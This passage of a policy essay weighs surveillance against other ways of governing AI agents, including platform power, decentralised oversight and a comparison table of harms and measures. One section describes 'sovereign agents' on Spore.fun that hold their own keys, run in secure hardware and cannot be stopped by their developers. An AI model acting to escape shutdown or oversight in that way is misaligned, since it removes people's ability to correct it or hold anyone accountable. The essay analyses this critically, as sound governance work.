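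Abuse is the more serious problem. A state that can detect any small group planning an attack can also detect one planning an opposition party. Bostrom acknowledges that building the means for "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if nobody intends to use them. He suggests structured transparency as a safeguard, so that several independent parties must agree before the system reveals anything. As with shared decryption keys, this fails if one government controls enough of the parties. Lasting worldwide tyranny could be a catastrophe on the scale that Bostrom wants to prevent, so anyone arguing for wider monitoring has to weigh the two risks against each other.

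#### Defence without watching everyone

The third and fifth steps also depend on no other defence being good enough, which seems wrong for the cyberattacks of 2026. In its plan, the NCSC tells organisations to take unnecessary systems off the public internet, fix known weaknesses, limit how many requests an account can make, and plant false credentials that no legitimate user would use. The FBI recommends containing attacks automatically and requiring human approval for payments, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. None of these measures requires knowing what people do with agents on their own computers.

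The NCSC also recommends detailed logs of requests, which record legitimate visitors too, and tests that block automated tools, which will block many legitimate agents. Free certificates could help by letting a service admit agents with a good history. Martin reports that the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on.

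Developers can also make the models they release less dangerous. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training material for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these restrictions. The reduction is modest, and the new model still did better than its predecessor, so removing this data can at most delay the danger.

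The strongest reply is that wider monitoring would miss the person in Bostrom's argument unless it extended to private computers. If a government ordered every deployer to log everything, that person would use a downloaded model. To reach them, the government would have to inspect software on every private computer, or ban private computers capable of running such models. Monitoring only commercial agents would take away most users' privacy without stopping a determined attacker. It would catch careless criminals, but targeted checks by deployers can catch many of those too.

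### Who controls the agent

Bostrom worries about individuals with too much power, but Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) think powerful companies are the likelier danger. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, they expect the first successful agents to be "platform agents", run by the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media, or by AI companies trying to replace them. These companies already have the users, the data and the money to buy up competitors.

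Today's recommendation systems mostly influence people in aggregate, and any one person ignores most targeted advertisements. A platform's agent would know its user from years of messages, purchases and plans. It could steer the user towards products that pay the platform a commission, choose what news they see, and refuse tasks that the platform dislikes. Leaving would be difficult because a competitor's agent would have to learn about the user from scratch.

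Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates" instead, which act only for their users and run on the users' own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Such an agent could read a platform's pages and pass on the useful parts, so the platform would learn less about the user. They call for open standards, rules against shutting out competitors, and public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own.

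The concern about concentration has some support, since nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied ran on models from three companies. It is also connected to the worry about states, because a government can only search people's agent records if somebody has collected them, and a few large platforms would be the most convenient source. A rule that pushes everyone towards certified deployers would make both problems worse.

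But an agent that is loyal to its user may not be accountable to anyone else. A landlord's agent can deceive tenants on the landlord's behalf, and if the only log is on the landlord's computer, the landlord can delete it. Commitments published at the time would show that the log had existed, and a court could treat its disappearance as evidence against the landlord. The tenants' own copies of the messages would often matter more. Agent advocates also depend on the kind of independent models that attackers use. Restricting open weights would hinder some attackers but also strengthen the companies that Kapoor and colleagues fear.

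### Decentralised oversight, and agents nobody can switch off

Chan and colleagues suggest that users, or representatives accountable to them, could control the collected data through a trust. For example, a compute provider's logs could stay encrypted until several such representatives approved a request. This would divide control over the records, but someone would still have to collect them.

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong propose building the rules into the infrastructure. A payment network could, for example, delay every transfer above a certain amount by a day, without identifying the agent or reading its instructions. But the people who design the network would then govern everyone who uses it, usually without having been elected. Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination. These are sensible, but they require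 an institution that can hear complaints and change the rules, which decentralised networks often lack.

Dividing control over records among several parties is very different from dividing control over the agent itself. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes Spore.fun, a platform where agents run inside secure hardware on a network of machines with many owners. The agents hold their own cryptographic keys, issue digital tokens to raise money, and can create new agents. Secure hardware can protect users' logs from an auditor, but here it protects the agent from everyone, including its developers. Once an agent is running, they can't stop it or obtain its keys.

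If such an agent defrauds someone, the owner of each machine can truthfully say they couldn't see what it was computing. The hardware's maker can't look inside either, and the people who run the blockchain process all valid transactions alike. Hu and Rong conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates" across the layers. Even finding a responsible person may not help. A court sentenced a co-founder of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, to more than five years in prison, and the service kept running.

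This is a good objection to agents without an off switch, but others can still restrict what these agents do. Hu and Rong treat resistance to being stopped as a matter of degree. Truth Terminal, an agent that attracted a $50,000 investment through its social media posts, depended on a platform that could have suspended its account. Exchanges, banks and shops can also refuse to deal with an agent unless a named party can stop it. And the law can hold people responsible for releasing something they knew they couldn't control, much as it can for someone who releases a dangerous animal. That may deter a company from releasing such an agent, though it won't stop one that is already running.

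### Different harms, different measures

The case for wider monitoring depends on the kind of harm:

| Harm | Most useful measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by known companies' agents | Targeted records from both sides | Disputes where both sides kept nothing |
| Fraud through commercial agents | Deployer checks, identifiers, access to named accounts | Criminals who move to their own hardware |
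| Accidents with self-hosted agents | Liability and logs kept by the user | Users who can't pay or can't be found |
| Break-ins by self-hosted agents | Protection at the target | Organisations with poor security |
| Agents nobody can stop | Rules before release, refusal by services | Agents already running |
| Devastation by a small group | Control of materials, caution in releasing models | Possibly the worst cases |

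For the first three, the people responsible usually have a name, money or an account they want to keep. Records of particular actions can deter them, and a court can often repair the damage by ordering a refund or compensation, so collecting everyone else's records would add little.

Systems need their own protection against break-ins because the victim may never identify the attacker. Records of requests to the victim's own systems still help the victim find out what the attacker took and warn others. This approach is weakest for organisations that can't afford good security. Public money for a small hospital's defences would protect its patients more reliably than logging what everyone else does with their agents.

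The need for mass surveillance is still disputed for harm that is both catastrophic and irreversible. If a dangerous technology needs rare materials or specialised equipment, governments can watch the few suppliers. They can also prepare defences such as vaccines, if these would work in time. Bostrom's argument for mass surveillance is strong only if a technology is cheap, needs nothing that anyone could control, and leaves no time to defend against it. Nobody has shown that AI agents have created such a technology, but it remains possible that they will. People may accept a serious risk of tyranny to prevent this only if they think it likely, and the attacks of 2026 are too ordinary to show how likely it is.
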